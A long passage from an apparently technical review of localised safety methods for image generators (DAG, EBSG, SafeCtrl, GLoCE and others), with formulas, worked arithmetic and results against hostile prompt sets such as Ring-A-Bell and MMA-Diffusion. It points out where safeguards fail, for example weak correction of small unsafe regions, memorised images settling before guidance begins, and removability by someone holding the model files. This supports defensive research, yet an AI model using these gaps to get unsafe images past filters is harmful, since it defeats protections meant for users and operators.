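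At step 5, the classifier caught 88.4 per cent of prompts for nudity and 85.2 per cent of prompts for violence, averaged over five image models. The thresholds used wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless prompts. Step 15 alone gave an overall average of 92.2 per cent, and combining steps 5, 10 and 15 gave 94.5 per cent.

The main benefit of combining steps is fewer false alarms. An operator has to fix the threshold before use, so Li and colleagues also set it using 200 separate harmless prompts, aiming for at most 7.5 per cent false alarms. On new harmless prompts, the classifiers for steps 5, 10 and 15 alone wrongly flagged 15.9, 13.5 and 10.4 per cent, while the combined classifier wrongly flagged 4.2 per cent. A gate that relied on step 5 alone would therefore intervene in many harmless images.

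These results are more about risky prompts than unsafe images, because Li and colleagues want to stop a risky prompt even if the attack would have failed. A correct detection at step 5 therefore doesn't show that an unsafe image was forming. Some of the signal may come from the text itself, which directly affects the activations. The method stops the run without locating an unsafe region, but a localised method could use the same score to decide when to intervene.

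The location of the concept becomes clear later in sampling. Zhang and colleagues cite the low early accuracy of SafeCtrl's masks as a reason to suppress mainly in the later stages. The masks' accuracy levels off only at about step 40 of 50, which is hard to reconcile with *Concept Corrector*, where a correction that began at step 40 on the same image model left nudity in more than half the images. SafeCtrl still removed most of the nudity in its own test, so it probably starts well before its masks are most accurate, or corrects the image much faster than Concept Corrector does.

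With SafeCtrl's smoothing, a brief false detection lingers in the mask but fades to 9 per cent of its weight after two steps and below 3 per cent after three. In EBSG, the gate would stay open after such a detection.

### Varying the strength over the run

A method can also change how strongly it intervenes as sampling proceeds. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) presents a controller for this that adds a further correction to an existing safeguard such as SLD or SAFREE.

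At each step the controller chooses between a full correction, a milder one that spares harmless parts of the prompt, and none. It rules out a correction that overlaps too much with the harmless content. Where a map of the affected places is available, it also rules out a correction whose average weight on that map is below 0.08, so a small weapon might get no extra correction at all. If ũ is the chosen correction, the controller applies

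u = (1 − ρ) · α · ũ

The factor α brings the correction closer in strength to the original safeguard's own correction. For SAFREE, α must lie between 0.94 and 1.22. The release coefficient ρ is zero for the first 72 per cent of the run and then rises steadily to a maximum of 0.85. In a run of 50 steps, the correction is at full strength until step 36, half strength at step 43 and 15 per cent from step 48. The original safeguard stays active throughout.

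On MMA-Diffusion, the share of images that NudeNet classified as nude fell from 60.1 per cent with SAFREE alone to 16.7 per cent with the controller. Five human annotators who did not know which method had made each image judged 13.1 per cent unsafe. The controller added about 0.16 seconds to SAFREE's 4.9 seconds per image.

The researchers then replaced each of the controller's five parts in turn with SAFREE's default behaviour. Replacing the part that sets α and ρ did the most harm, raising the share of nude images to 49.2 per cent. The other four replacements gave between 39.4 and 46.2 per cent. Timing clearly matters, but the late release probably doesn't prevent nudity, since it only weakens the correction. The benefit more likely comes from keeping the correction at full strength through the first 72 per cent of the run. The experiment changed α and ρ together, so it can't separate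 their effects.

### Images that settle within five steps

All these methods assume that, for some period, the concept is detectable and the image can still change. In *Detect-and-Guide*, Li and colleagues found cases where that period hardly exists. They divide the nudity that DAG failed to remove into two types. The easier type appears late in denoising, for example on a person in a painting in the background of a gallery, and a stronger correction can usually remove it.

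The harder type occurs when a prompt triggers an image that the model memorised during training. Sampling then settles on that image in fewer than five steps, and guidance has little effect afterwards. DAG's warm-up lasts five steps, so its first correction comes after this point. SEGA and the three SLD settings have even longer warm-ups. Li and colleagues also found that safety guidance in the early stages severely changes the picture, so removing the warm-up would not be a simple fix.

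DAG has a second rule that delays intervention. If its map marks at least 80 per cent of the image, it applies no correction, on the assumption that no distinct object has formed yet. This is reasonable for the first few steps, but a close-up of a naked body could also fill that much of the picture, and the rule would then leave it uncorrected.

Li and colleagues leave identifying memorised images to future work. Methods that alter the text embedding before sampling have an advantage with prompts that produce memorised images, because they act from the first step. This holds only if they recognise the prompt as unsafe or change every prompt. A detector that reads activations at step 5 would probably be too late to guide a repair, but it could still stop the run or restart it with a changed embedding.

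## Changing the image inside the region

After identifying what to suppress, where and when, a safeguard must change the image. It can alter the predicted noise, the text information that reaches each location, the image features inside the denoiser, or the pixels. The choice affects how the method fails. A change to the noise may be too weak to clothe a small figure, a replacement may not suit the scene, and a blur leaves an obvious patch.

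### A push that grows with the region

DAG, the method from *Detect-and-Guide*, keeps the safety guidance of SLD and SEGA but confines it to a detected region. Li and colleagues combine three noise predictions:

ε̂ = ε(z) + s_g [ε(z, p) − ε(z) − S · M · (ε(z, c_s) − ε(z))]

Here p is the user's prompt, c_s describes the unsafe concept and s_g is the ordinary guidance scale. The mask M is 1 where DAG's map has a value of at least 0.01 and SEGA's own test also selects the entry. (The formula in the paper's text drops a term, so this version follows its list of coefficients.)

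The strength S is the product of an area factor and an attention factor. To get the area factor, DAG finds connected groups of cells where the map is at least 0.5 and treats each group as one object. The factor is five times the object's share of the grid. The attention factor is the map's value divided by 0.01, capped at 5, so any location with a map value of 0.05 or more gets the full 5. (The printed formula uses a maximum, but the stated range of 1 to 5 requires a minimum.)

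On a 64 × 64 grid, which has 4,096 cells, this gives:

| Cells in the object | Approximate size in pixels | Area factor | S with an attention factor of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 256 × 256 | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| 164 | 102 × 102 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 80 × 80 | 0.12 | 0.61 |

Suppose the prompt describes exactly the unsafe content, so that ε(z, p) and ε(z, c_s) are equal. The term in square brackets is then the prompt's usual push multiplied by 1 − S. This factor is −5.25 for the largest object, so guidance pushes the image strongly away from nudity. For the smallest object it is 0.39, so guidance still pushes the image towards nudity, but less strongly than usual. The factor is zero when the object covers about 4 per cent of the picture, because the pushes towards and away from nudity cancel.

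Real prompts rarely match the unsafe description so exactly, but the problem remains for small unsafe areas. A knife, a wound or a figure in the background can easily cover less than 4 per cent of the image. DAG also measures each object separately, so each of ten small figures gets the same weak correction as a single figure.

Li and colleagues introduced the area factor after seeing that three marble sculptures of different sizes needed corrections of different strengths. With this factor, a small nude figure in a painting on a gallery wall gets a weaker correction than a large one standing in the gallery.

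False detections do little damage. If three isolated cells on a bare wall exceed 0.5, each forms a separate object, and S is only about 0.006. The experiments show both effects. In the table, the removal rate is for I2P's sexual prompts, and FID measures how far images from harmless COCO prompts differ from the unprotected model's.

| Version | Removal rate (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| SLD, strong setting | 81 | 41.1 |
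| DAG with SLD's test | 98 | 28.0 |
| SEGA | 86 | 33.5 |
| DAG with SEGA's test | 92 | 23.7 |
| The same, without the area factor | 97 | 38.6 |
| The same, without the attention factor | 54 | 15.9 |

Without the area factor, DAG removed more nudity but changed harmless images more than SEGA alone did. The drop to 54 per cent without the attention factor fits the arithmetic above, since an object must then cover a fifth of the picture before the correction cancels a fully unsafe prompt.

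DAG removed more nudity than SLD and disturbed harmless images less. The mask isn't the only reason, because DAG can also apply a much stronger correction. Its coefficient can reach about 20 for a very large object, while SLD caps its coefficient at 1. Confining the correction to a region probably helps mainly by making that strength tolerable.

### Pushing towards a safe counterpart

DAG pushes the image away from a description without saying what should take its place. EBSG gives each family of unsafe phrases a safe counterpart, called an anchor, and pushes from one to the other. Once its gate is open, Kil and colleagues add a correction to the ordinary guided noise ε̂:

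ε̂_safe = ε̂ + s_h Σ_f M_f ⊙ [ε(z, a_f) − ε(z, h_f)]

For family f, h_f is the average embedding of the unsafe phrases, a_f is the average embedding of the anchors, and M_f is the region mask. The scale s_h is 20 for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For example, one entry of the guided noise might be 0.75, with predictions of 0.12 for "naked body" and 0.09 for "clothed body". If the mask value is 1, the entry becomes 0.75 + 20 × (0.09 − 0.12) = 0.15.

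Subtracting one prediction from the other cancels what the two descriptions share. Suppose a prediction has one coordinate for the presence of a body and another for clothing. "Naked body" might be (1, −0.5) and "clothed body" (1, 0.5). Pushing away from "naked body" alone moves the prediction in the direction (−1, 0.5), which adds clothing but also removes the body. Subtracting "naked body" from "clothed body" gives (0, 1), which only adds clothing.

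This works best when the anchor keeps the subject. The pairs for nudity do this, and Kil and colleagues recommend it in their general advice for writing anchors. But the anchors for "blood splatter" include "clean scene" and "empty room", which might remove the person along with the blood. The anchors for weapon attacks include "handshake" and "friendly greeting", which would turn an armed robbery into a different event.

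The family ablation supports the idea that a precise direction keeps the subject in the picture. Using families instead of one pooled concept raised the average safety rate from 67.6 to 73.6 per cent. The breakdown shows where the gain came from:

| Average over seven I2P categories (%) | Safe | Partly unsafe | Fully unsafe | Not relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 57.4 | 16.2 | 12.1 | 14.3 |
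| One pooled concept | 53.8 | 13.8 | 12.6 | 19.8 |

The share of fully unsafe images hardly changed. Almost all the improvement came from images that still showed something relevant to the category. For violence and illegal activity, the pooled version produced fewer fully unsafe images than the version with families. But in the illegal category, 52 per cent of the pooled version's images were irrelevant, compared with 38 per cent for the version with families. Families would therefore be of little benefit to an operator who only wants to keep unsafe images from users, but of more benefit to one who also wants to give users something close to their request.

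Choosing the settings matters at least as much. The 73.6 per cent came from setting the scale, gate threshold and mask thresholds separately for each category. With one shared configuration, the average was 66.0 per cent. Another test used one unsafe phrase and one anchor for each family, written by a language model and left unedited. The average was 69.8 per cent, but the rate for sexual content fell from 98.3 to 86.7 per cent. A quickly written list of phrases is a reasonable start, but it needs testing.

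EBSG's typical failure is anchor drift, in which the image moves too close to the anchor and loses details of the prompt. In an example from Kil and colleagues, "nude woman at a sunny beach" can turn into a generic picture of a clothed person at a beach. For sexual content, the scale can be raised a long way before this becomes serious. The safety rate stayed at 96.7 per cent or more for scales from 10 to 100, and fell to 73.3 per cent at 500. An image counts towards these rates if it shows a relevant person who isn't fully nude, so it could lose the woman's pose or the composition and still count.

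The method is also slow. With four families, each denoising step takes about 11 passes through the denoiser instead of the usual two. Ordinary guidance takes two passes, the gate takes one, and each family takes two, one for its unsafe phrases and one for its anchors. On an RTX 3090 graphics card, an image took 14.0 seconds, compared with 2.6 without a safeguard and 8.7 with SAFREE. Cutting the run from 50 steps to 10 reduced the time to 2.8 seconds, with an average safety rate of 60.2 per cent.

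### How local is a masked correction?

EBSG's masks never reach zero, so a large scale can produce a substantial push even where the weight is small. Kil and colleagues use a steepness of 10 and a threshold β of 0.10 for nudity, which gives the location with the lowest attention a weight of 1/(1 + e) = 0.27. Multiplying by the scale of 20 gives an effective scale of about 5.4. Ordinary guidance towards the user's prompt has a scale of 7.5, so even the part of the picture that looks least like nudity is pushed with a comparable coefficient.

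The same calculation for other categories, using the published settings for Stable Diffusion 1.4, gives very different results:

| Category | Scale | Text threshold β | Lowest weight | Lowest effective scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 20 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 5.4 |
| Violence | 22.5 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.1 |
| Self-harm | 7.5 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 2.0 |
| Hate | 27.5 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 2.1 |
| Harassment | 30 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 8.1 |

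Once the gate is open, these are lower limits, because the image mask can only raise the weight. Assigning each location to one family doesn't remove the background either, because the assigned family keeps its weight.

The background can still stay almost unchanged, because the correction also depends on how much the two predictions differ there. "Naked body" and "clothed body" should lead to similar predictions for an empty wall. Suppose the predictions differ by 0.03 on the torso and by 0.002 on the wall. The torso then gets a correction of 20 × 0.03 = 0.6, and the wall gets 5.4 × 0.002 = 0.011, about 56 times less. The mask accounts for a factor of 3.7 and the difference in predictions for a factor of 15, so in this example choosing a closely matched pair protects the wall more than the mask does.

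A poorly matched pair would give much less protection. For example, "pool of blood" and "empty room" probably lead to different predictions over the whole floor and walls. The higher threshold for violence helps here, but harassment has a low threshold and the largest scale.

Even if the mask were exactly zero in the background, the background could still change. At the next denoising step, the network takes the whole latent as input, including the corrected part, and predicts new noise everywhere. Its convolutions combine information from neighbouring locations and its self-attention combines information from distant ones, so a local correction can affect other parts of the image. For example, if the correction gives a figure a red coat, the denoiser may add a red reflection to a nearby window. Such changes often make the result look natural.

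### Changing what the text contributes

The next group of methods leaves the guidance formula alone and changes the output of cross-attention, where the prompt's content enters the image features.

SafeCtrl computes cross-attention twice. The ordinary output Z uses the denoiser's own key and value projections. A second output Z′ uses the same prompt and image queries, but with new key and value projections trained for safety. Zhang and colleagues blend them with the region mask M:

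Z_new = Z ⊙ (1 − M) + Z′ ⊙ M

If one feature is 10 in the ordinary output and 2 in the safe one, a mask value of 0.7 gives 10 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.7 = 4.4. A location with a mask value of zero keeps the ordinary output.

Direct preference optimisation trains the new projections on pairs of whole images, one safe and one unsafe. It rewards the adjusted model for predicting the noise better than a frozen copy does on the safe image and worse on the unsafe one. Nothing in the training indicates where the unsafe part is, and the mask limits the projections only when the system makes new images.

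As a result, SafeCtrl has no fixed substitute for an unsafe concept. In the published examples, a ghost became a snowman, a monster became a cat and a gun became a toy. These replacements fit their surroundings well, but an operator can't specify them in advance. A toy gun could also break a rule against weapons in children's pictures, so the training pairs would have to reflect that rule.

*Concept Replacer*, by the same group, lets the operator choose. Zhang and colleagues supply a second prompt and use it inside the mask:

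Z = M · softmax(QK_Rᵀ/√d) V_R + (1 − M) · softmax(QK_Pᵀ/√d) V_P

The denoiser's existing projections compute K_P and V_P from the user's prompt and K_R and V_R from the replacement prompt, so this part needs no training. If the mask covers a naked figure and the replacement prompt describes clothes, the figure receives information about clothes while the rest of the picture still follows the user's prompt.

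How much the replacement can change the image depends on the noise level at which it starts. The team tested this by replacing the actor Brad Pitt with Leonardo DiCaprio from different starting levels. Starting above level 900 of 1,000 changed the picture substantially, while starting later, at lower levels, kept its structure. They chose level 666 as a compromise. This suits a change of face or clothing but may work less well for a sexual act, because the positions of the bodies are largely settled by then and could still suggest the act after the figures are clothed.

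A fixed replacement also doesn't adapt to the scene. In one example from the SafeCtrl paper, Concept Replacer put pyjamas on a person in a garden. In that paper's comparison on I2P, Concept Replacer left 126 detections of nudity and SafeCtrl left 55. SafeCtrl's images also stayed closer to the originals, with an FID of 12.1 compared with 17.9 for Concept Replacer. These results favour the learned method for nudity, but its developers ran the comparison, and the two systems also find their regions differently.

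Within a single layer, SafeCtrl's blend leaves features unchanged wherever the mask is zero. Later layers then mix the altered features with those around them, as they do after a masked noise correction, so safe areas can still change, although SafeCtrl describes them as "entirely untouched".

### Subtracting a direction

CASteer changes cross-attention outputs without a second prompt. Kil and colleagues, who compared it with EBSG, describe it as a method that computes steering vectors for a concept in advance and applies them while the image forms. A steering vector is a direction in the space of features that represents a concept. A common way to subtract one, if v has length one and h is the feature vector at some location, is

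h′ = h − β (h · v) v

The product h · v measures how much of the concept the location contains, and β sets how much of it to remove. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and β = 1. A location with h = (5, 0) has h · v = 3, so the rule subtracts (1.8, 2.4) and leaves (3.2, −2.4). A location with h = (4, −3) has h · v = 0 and stays the same.

This rule needs no region mask because the correction is stronger where the concept is stronger. Without the factor h · v, the rule would subtract the same vector everywhere and change every location equally. The result depends on how cleanly v represents the concept. If the direction for nudity also contains skin tones, the rule will alter faces and hands.

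Steering with CASteer added no measurable time to sampling in Kil and colleagues' comparison, but its safety rate varied widely between categories. The rate was 90.0 per cent for violence, slightly above EBSG's 88.3, but 23.3 per cent for shocking content, where EBSG reached 93.3. When the researchers suppressed all seven categories at once, CASteer's rate for violence fell to 46.7 per cent and EBSG's to 85.0. This may be because the directions for different kinds of harm overlap, so that removing one distorts another, but the comparison didn't test this.

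In DTVI, Tan and colleagues add a visual stage to the text stage. The visual stage also subtracts steering vectors inside the denoiser. A direction in the image features can catch nudity that the prompt's wording doesn't reveal, as with a prompt for a Renaissance painting.

### Replacing features behind a gate

Subtracting a direction removes a concept without replacing it. In *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Lim and Chun replace the concept's features with those of a related, acceptable concept. Their method, GLoCE, adds a small module to the outputs of the denoiser's layers. To erase George Clooney, for example, the module could replace his features with those of "a person".

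The module needs no gradient training. The researchers generate a few images of the target concept and a few of the replacement, then collect the feature vectors from every location over many denoising steps, which yields thousands of vectors. For each concept, they compute the average vector (μ_t for the target and μ_m for the replacement) and the principal components, which are the directions in which the vectors vary most. In one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4, where vectors have 640 numbers, a small number of directions accounted for most of the variation, so the module can use thin matrices V_t and V_m that contain only the leading directions.

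For a feature vector X, the replacement is

X′ = η [ μ_m + V_m V_mᵀ (I − V_t V_tᵀ)(X − μ_t) ]

where η sets the overall strength. The calculation subtracts the target's average, removes the target's main directions, keeps only what fits the replacement's main directions, and adds the replacement's average.

In a two-dimensional example, let the target's main direction be (1, 0) and the replacement's (0, 1), with averages μ_t = (4, 1) and μ_m = (0, 1), and η = 1. The vector X = (5, 3) differs from the target's average by (1, 2). Removing the target's direction leaves (0, 2), which already lies along the replacement's direction. Adding the replacement's average gives (0, 3). The first coordinate, which identified the target, is now 0, and the second, which might represent lighting or the angle of the head, is still 3.

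Mapping to a set of directions avoids the need for the original image to line up with an image of the replacement. Lee and colleagues considered matching each location directly to the same location in the replacement image, but a location with a face in one might contain a curtain in the other, and the match would turn the face into part of a curtain.

Applied everywhere, this replacement would damage other people in the image, so GLoCE puts a gate at each location:

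f(X) = (1 − s) X + s X′, with s = σ( α (‖Vᵀ(X − β)‖² − γ) )

Here σ is the sigmoid, and β is the average for a broader category such as "a celebrity". Subtracting β leaves the features that distinguish the target from other celebrities, and the columns of V are the main directions of that remainder. The squared length measures how strongly the location shows those features.

To set the threshold γ, the researchers generate images of similar concepts that they want to preserve, such as Morgan Freeman when erasing George Clooney. They record the highest score in each image, since a face occupies only some of the locations, and set γ to the average of these scores plus τ₁ times their variance. The steepness α makes the gate almost binary. If τ₁ is 5, s rises from 0.5 at the threshold to 0.99 when the score is only 0.005 higher.

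Continuing the example, let β = (1, 1) and let V contain the single direction (1, 0). The target's vector (5, 3) has a score of (5 − 1)² = 16, and another celebrity's vector (2, 3) has a score of 1. If the preserved celebrities' highest scores have an average of 4 and a variance of 1, then γ = 4 + 5 × 1 = 9. The gate opens for the target because 16 is above 9, and it stays closed for the other celebrity.

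This gate works from the image features, so unlike a mask from text attention, it doesn't need a word for the target in the prompt. In the published examples with two celebrities, such as "A portrait of Elon Musk and Amanda Seyfried", it changed one person and largely preserved the other.

The strict threshold protects similar people, but it can miss weak examples of the target. A small or half-hidden face may score no higher than a preserved celebrity's clearest feature, in which case the gate stays closed. GLoCE suits concepts with a recognisable set of features. Lee and colleagues also tested it on artistic styles, but they acknowledge that a style is not confined to particular regions.

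The GLoCE paper criticises SLD because users can switch it off. GLoCE is harder to notice because it is part of the network, but someone with the model's files could probably remove it too. An ungated replacement would be linear, so developers could often merge it into a neighbouring layer's weights. GLoCE's gate makes it non-linear, so it has to remain a separate component.

### A local method with a global first stage

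NLCE, another method for localised concept erasure, works in three stages. It first edits the keys and values that the denoiser computes from the text. An attention gate then finds where the concept remains, and the last stage sets the features there to zero.

Only the second and third stages depend on position. The first can affect any part of the image, because a key or value belongs to a token and has no position in the image. Cross-attention compares the same keys with the queries at every location, and every location that gives weight to the token receives the same edited value. Editing "nude" in "a nude statue beside a fountain" can therefore also affect the fountain, wherever its locations attend to that token.

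Running the global edit first makes sense because, if it removes most of the concept, the gate has less to find and the last stage has fewer features to erase. But a comparison that switches off only the gate would miss any damage from the global edit. A fair test of how local NLCE's changes are would compare the background of its image with that of the unprotected model's image, using the same prompt and starting noise.

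Setting features to zero also doesn't specify what should fill the region, because zero doesn't encode "clothed" or "empty". The denoiser may continue the surrounding wall or cloth, but it may rebuild the figure if the nearby features still show a head and legs. Later layers may never have received a patch of zeros during training. GLoCE's replacement features are probably easier for those layers to handle because they resemble features from real generations.

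### Blurring or repainting the pixels

*Disciplined Diffusion* takes the simplest approach and applies a Gaussian blur to the unsafe region. The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, and the weights fall with distance. For an image x and a region mask M, blurring only the region amounts to

x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ blur(x)

Where M is zero, the pixels do not change. None of the methods that act during denoising can guarantee this, because later steps may spread their effects.

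How much a blur hides inside the region depends on its width relative to the size of the content. A Gaussian blur of width σ multiplies the contrast of a repeating pattern with period P by e^(−2π²σ²/P²). With σ = 8 pixels, a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels keeps less than 1 per cent of its contrast, while one that repeats every 128 pixels keeps about 93 per cent. The blur would therefore remove fine anatomical detail but leave the colour and outline of a large naked body clearly visible. It would do even less to hide a pool of blood, which would still look like a red pool.

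A blurred patch also shows roughly where the system detected something, which can help a user with an innocent request understand what went wrong.

GuardPaint repaints the region instead. Inpainting generates new content for part of a picture so that it fits the rest. In a common version, each denoising step keeps the new latent inside the mask and restores the old one outside it:

z ← M ⊙ z_new + (1 − M) ⊙ z_old

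Restoring the old latent at every step prevents changes inside the region from accumulating outside it. The decoder may still alter pixels near the boundary, because each pixel depends on several neighbouring locations in the latent. GuardPaint softens the edge of its mask, which hides the seam but also mixes old and new content there.

Inpainting can replace a naked torso with a plausible shirt, which a blur can't do, but it depends more on an accurate mask. If the mask misses the legs of a nude figure, the model has to paint a shirt that fits bare legs, and the surrounding body may lead it to paint more bare skin. This is a risk for a large nude because GuardPaint's first mask has a fixed size. Dhoot and colleagues reduce the risk by trying several repairs and letting the masked region grow.

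## How well suppression holds up against hostile and indirect prompts

A hostile or indirect prompt tests every stage of localised suppression, because a mistake in matching, locating, timing or changing the image can let unsafe content through. Most published tests cover nudity in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Some researchers score the images with a nudity detector and others with a vision-language model, and the choice of scorer can reverse the ranking of two methods.

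### Counting exposed body parts

Li and colleagues tested DAG, which applies safety guidance inside an attention mask, on the 931 sexual prompts of I2P. They also tested it on two hostile sets, the 1,000 prompts of MMA-Diffusion and 439 prompts they made with Ring-A-Bell from the more complex I2P prompts. They generated four images per prompt and counted exposed body parts with NudeNet.

DAG reduced the count on I2P from 1,070 to 86. The table gives removal rates in per cent for DAG and four other methods, two of which change the model's weights.

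| Method | What it changes | I2P | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD, strong setting | Guidance | 80.7 | 43.2 | 48.4 |
| SEGA | Guidance | 85.5 | 66.5 | 65.4 |
| DAG | Guidance inside a mask | 92.0 | 88.1 | 77.6 |
| ESD | Weights | 94.1 | 87.7 | 97.8 |
| MACE | Weights | 94.8 | 99.6 | 99.4 |

On prompts from ordinary users, DAG does almost as well as ESD and MACE, but on MMA-Diffusion it left 612 exposed body parts, compared with 16 for MACE. The printed table shows DAG's total as 127 because two entries in its row are swapped. Li and colleagues conclude that DAG is about as robust as methods that fine-tune the weights. This holds for ESD on Ring-A-Bell, but for neither ESD nor MACE on MMA-Diffusion. However, DAG's images match harmless prompts more closely than MACE's do.

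A removal rate also doesn't show how much nudity there was to begin with. Per 1,000 images, DAG reduced the nudity count from 287 to 23 on I2P and from 1,867 to 222 on Ring-A-Bell. Ring-A-Bell prompts with DAG still produce about three-quarters as much nudity as I2P prompts with no safeguard.

Much of what DAG fails to remove is bare male chests. On Ring-A-Bell it removed 92 per cent of exposed female chests but only 38 per cent of male ones. Excluding male chests raises its removal rates to 93 per cent on Ring-A-Bell and 82 per cent on MMA-Diffusion. For an operator who allows pictures of shirtless men, DAG is therefore somewhat more effective, though still well behind MACE.

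Weak guidance can fail completely on hostile prompts. The medium setting of SLD removed 38 per cent of the nudity on I2P, but on Ring-A-Bell the count was 7 per cent higher with SLD than without it. A good result on I2P therefore does not reliably predict how a method will handle hostile prompts.

The main localised result for Stable Diffusion 2.1 is from SafeCtrl, which cut detections on I2P from 586 to 55, a reduction of 91 per cent. DAG achieved a similar reduction on the same prompts, but the starting points differ because the developers of Stable Diffusion 2.1 filtered sexual images out of its training data.

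### When a low count is misleading

NudeNet finds no exposed body parts in a picture of a clothed person, but it also finds none in a picture of an empty room or coloured noise. Kil and colleagues show images that NudeNet labelled safe after excessive guidance had destroyed them. NudeNet also wrongly labels some images of people in swimwear or sports clothes unsafe.

To separate these cases, they used the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B to sort each image into one of four categories. For nudity, "safe" means a fully covered person, "partly unsafe" includes swimwear and underwear, and "fully unsafe" means explicit nudity. An image with no human figure is "not relevant" and lowers the safety rate, even though it is harmless.

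The two measures give very different results for the same images. The results here are percentages for the 151 P4D prompts. RECE edits the model's weights directly, and SGF adds a further guidance term to SAFREE.

| Method | Flagged by NudeNet | Fully unsafe | Not relevant | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 88.7 | 74.2 | 0.7 | 25.2 |
| RECE | 13.9 | 1.3 | 28.5 | 70.2 |
| SAFREE | 29.1 | 21.2 | 7.9 | 70.9 |
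| SAFREE with SGF | 6.0 | 25.8 | 4.0 | 70.2 |
| EBSG | 9.3 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 97.4 |

Three methods have a safety rate of about 70 per cent, but for different reasons. RECE almost never produces explicit nudity, but more than a quarter of its images have no person in them. SAFREE usually keeps the person but leaves a fifth of the images fully nude. On Ring-A-Bell, none of RECE's images were fully unsafe, but 45.6 per cent were irrelevant. A service that only has to keep nudity away from its users might reasonably prefer RECE to EBSG there, since 2.5 per cent of EBSG's images on that set were fully unsafe.

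The result for SGF is harder to explain, because NudeNet flagged 6 per cent of its images while the vision-language model rated 26 per cent fully nude. Part of the reason may be that the SGF version uses NudeNet during sampling, which would favour images it does not flag. Kil and colleagues also set a high detection threshold of 0.8 to reduce false alarms, so NudeNet probably missed some real nudity. SAFREE with SGF beats EBSG on all four hostile nudity sets by NudeNet's count, but EBSG does better on all four by the safety rate.

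EBSG's safety rates were 97.2 per cent on UnlearnDiff, 96.2 on Ring-A-Bell, 97.4 on P4D and 84.2 on MMA-Diffusion. The first three seem stable, because three repeated runs gave averages between 95.1 and 96.9 per cent, with standard deviations of 2 points or less. There are no repeated runs for MMA-Diffusion. It was EBSG's weakest set, with 15.4 per cent of images fully nude and only 66.9 per cent showing a fully covered person.

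ASCG, which steers the image with a classifier trained on noisy latents, did worse. Kil and colleagues report a safety rate of 0.590 on MMA-Diffusion, with 41 per cent of its images still fully nude. SAFREE alone reached 0.755 on the same benchmark, and adding ASCG raised the rate to 0.799. Combining them makes sense because SAFREE changes the text embedding before sampling and ASCG responds to the image as it forms, so each can suppress unsafe content that the other misses.

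### Two scores for the same undefended model

EBSG and ASCG come from the same research group, which used the same kind of judge and the same prompts for both. Yet the safety rate of unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Ring-A-Bell is 45.6 per cent in the EBSG paper and 21.5 per cent in the ASCG paper.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, since three runs for EBSG averaged 41.8 per cent with a standard deviation of 3 points. A change of judge is also unlikely, because the Ring-A-Bell scores for ESD, RECE and all four settings of SLD are identical in the two papers. NudeNet's results for the unprotected model also differ, at 63.3 and 68.4 per cent. The group most likely generated a new set of unprotected images with different settings.

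The baseline discrepancy affects how large an improvement looks. ASCG's 83.5 per cent on Ring-A-Bell is a gain of 62 points over the lower baseline but only 38 over the higher one. The weak setting of SLD scores 21.5 per cent in both papers, so it has no effect if the lower baseline is right and makes the model 24 points worse if the higher one is. SAFREE's score also differs, rising from 77.2 per cent in the ASCG paper to 83.5 in the EBSG paper, which would eliminate ASCG's lead over it on this set.

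### How far to trust the judge

To check the vision-language model's classifications, Kil and colleagues had 20 volunteers classify 400 images from the unprotected model, SAFREE and EBSG. For the 328 images with at least three votes, they compared the majority's choice with the vision-language model's. The two agreed on 82.6 per cent of these images when safe and partly unsafe counted as one category, as they do in the safety rate, and on 62.2 per cent when all four categories were kept separate.

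Agreement on the merged categories was highest for sexual content, at 93 per cent, and lowest for harassment, at 70 per cent. For harassment the exact category matched in only 45 per cent of cases. People also often find it hard to tell whether a picture shows mockery or a friendly joke, so part of this disagreement may come from the ambiguity of harassment itself.

The model's errors mostly overstate how unsafe an image is. It labeled 85 images fully unsafe, including 32 of the 34 that people put in that category, so 53 of those labels were too severe. When it labeled an image safe or partly unsafe, people agreed in 160 of 164 cases. The safety rates in these papers are therefore probably a little too low overall. The study doesn't report agreement separately for each method, so it doesn't show whether the overstatement affects EBSG and SAFREE equally.

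The "not relevant" category is also a weak test of whether the user got what they asked for. In the nudity tests, any clothed person counts as relevant, so an image of a clothed man in an office raises the safety rate even if the prompt describes a dancer on a stage.

### Harm other than nudity

Many I2P prompts are indirect, and they cover six kinds of harm besides sexual content. Kil and colleagues chose 60 prompts per category that an automatic classifier had scored high for inappropriate content. EBSG's lowest safety rates were 46.7 per cent for illegal activity and 58.3 per cent for self-harm.

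| Category | Fully unsafe without a safeguard | Fully unsafe with EBSG | Partly unsafe | Safe | Not relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 28.3 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 91.7 | 0.0 |
| Violence | 61.7 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 73.3 | 6.7 |
| Shocking | 85.0 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 88.3 | 3.3 |
| Hate | 73.3 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 56.7 | 16.7 |
| Harassment | 73.3 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 50.0 | 21.7 |
| Self-harm | 55.0 | 28.3 | 48.3 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
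| Illegal activity | 65.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 31.7 | 38.3 |

Illegal activity has the lowest safety rate mainly because so many of its images no longer show anything related to crime. Removing the drugs from a picture of drugs, for example, may leave nothing relevant. Only 15 per cent of its images were fully unsafe. Self-harm has a higher safety rate but is more worrying, since 28 per cent of its images were fully unsafe and only one in ten was clearly safe. The judge was instructed to rate a sad, solitary figure in a dark setting as partly unsafe, which may account for many of the images with that rating.

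With only 60 prompts, small differences in score could be due to chance. EBSG's 46.7 per cent for illegal activity is 28 images, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 35 to 59 per cent. TRCE, a method that changes the weights, scored 50.0 per cent for illegal activity and 60.0 per cent for self-harm, putting it ahead of EBSG by two images and one image respectively.

When EBSG suppressed all seven kinds of harm together, the share of fully unsafe images fell to 3.3 per cent for illegal activity and 5.0 per cent for self-harm. Kil and colleagues suggest that the phrases for one kind of harm also identify parts of another, such as self-harm within a violent scene. The safety rate for sexual content fell from 98.3 to 88.3 per cent, almost entirely because more images had no person in them.

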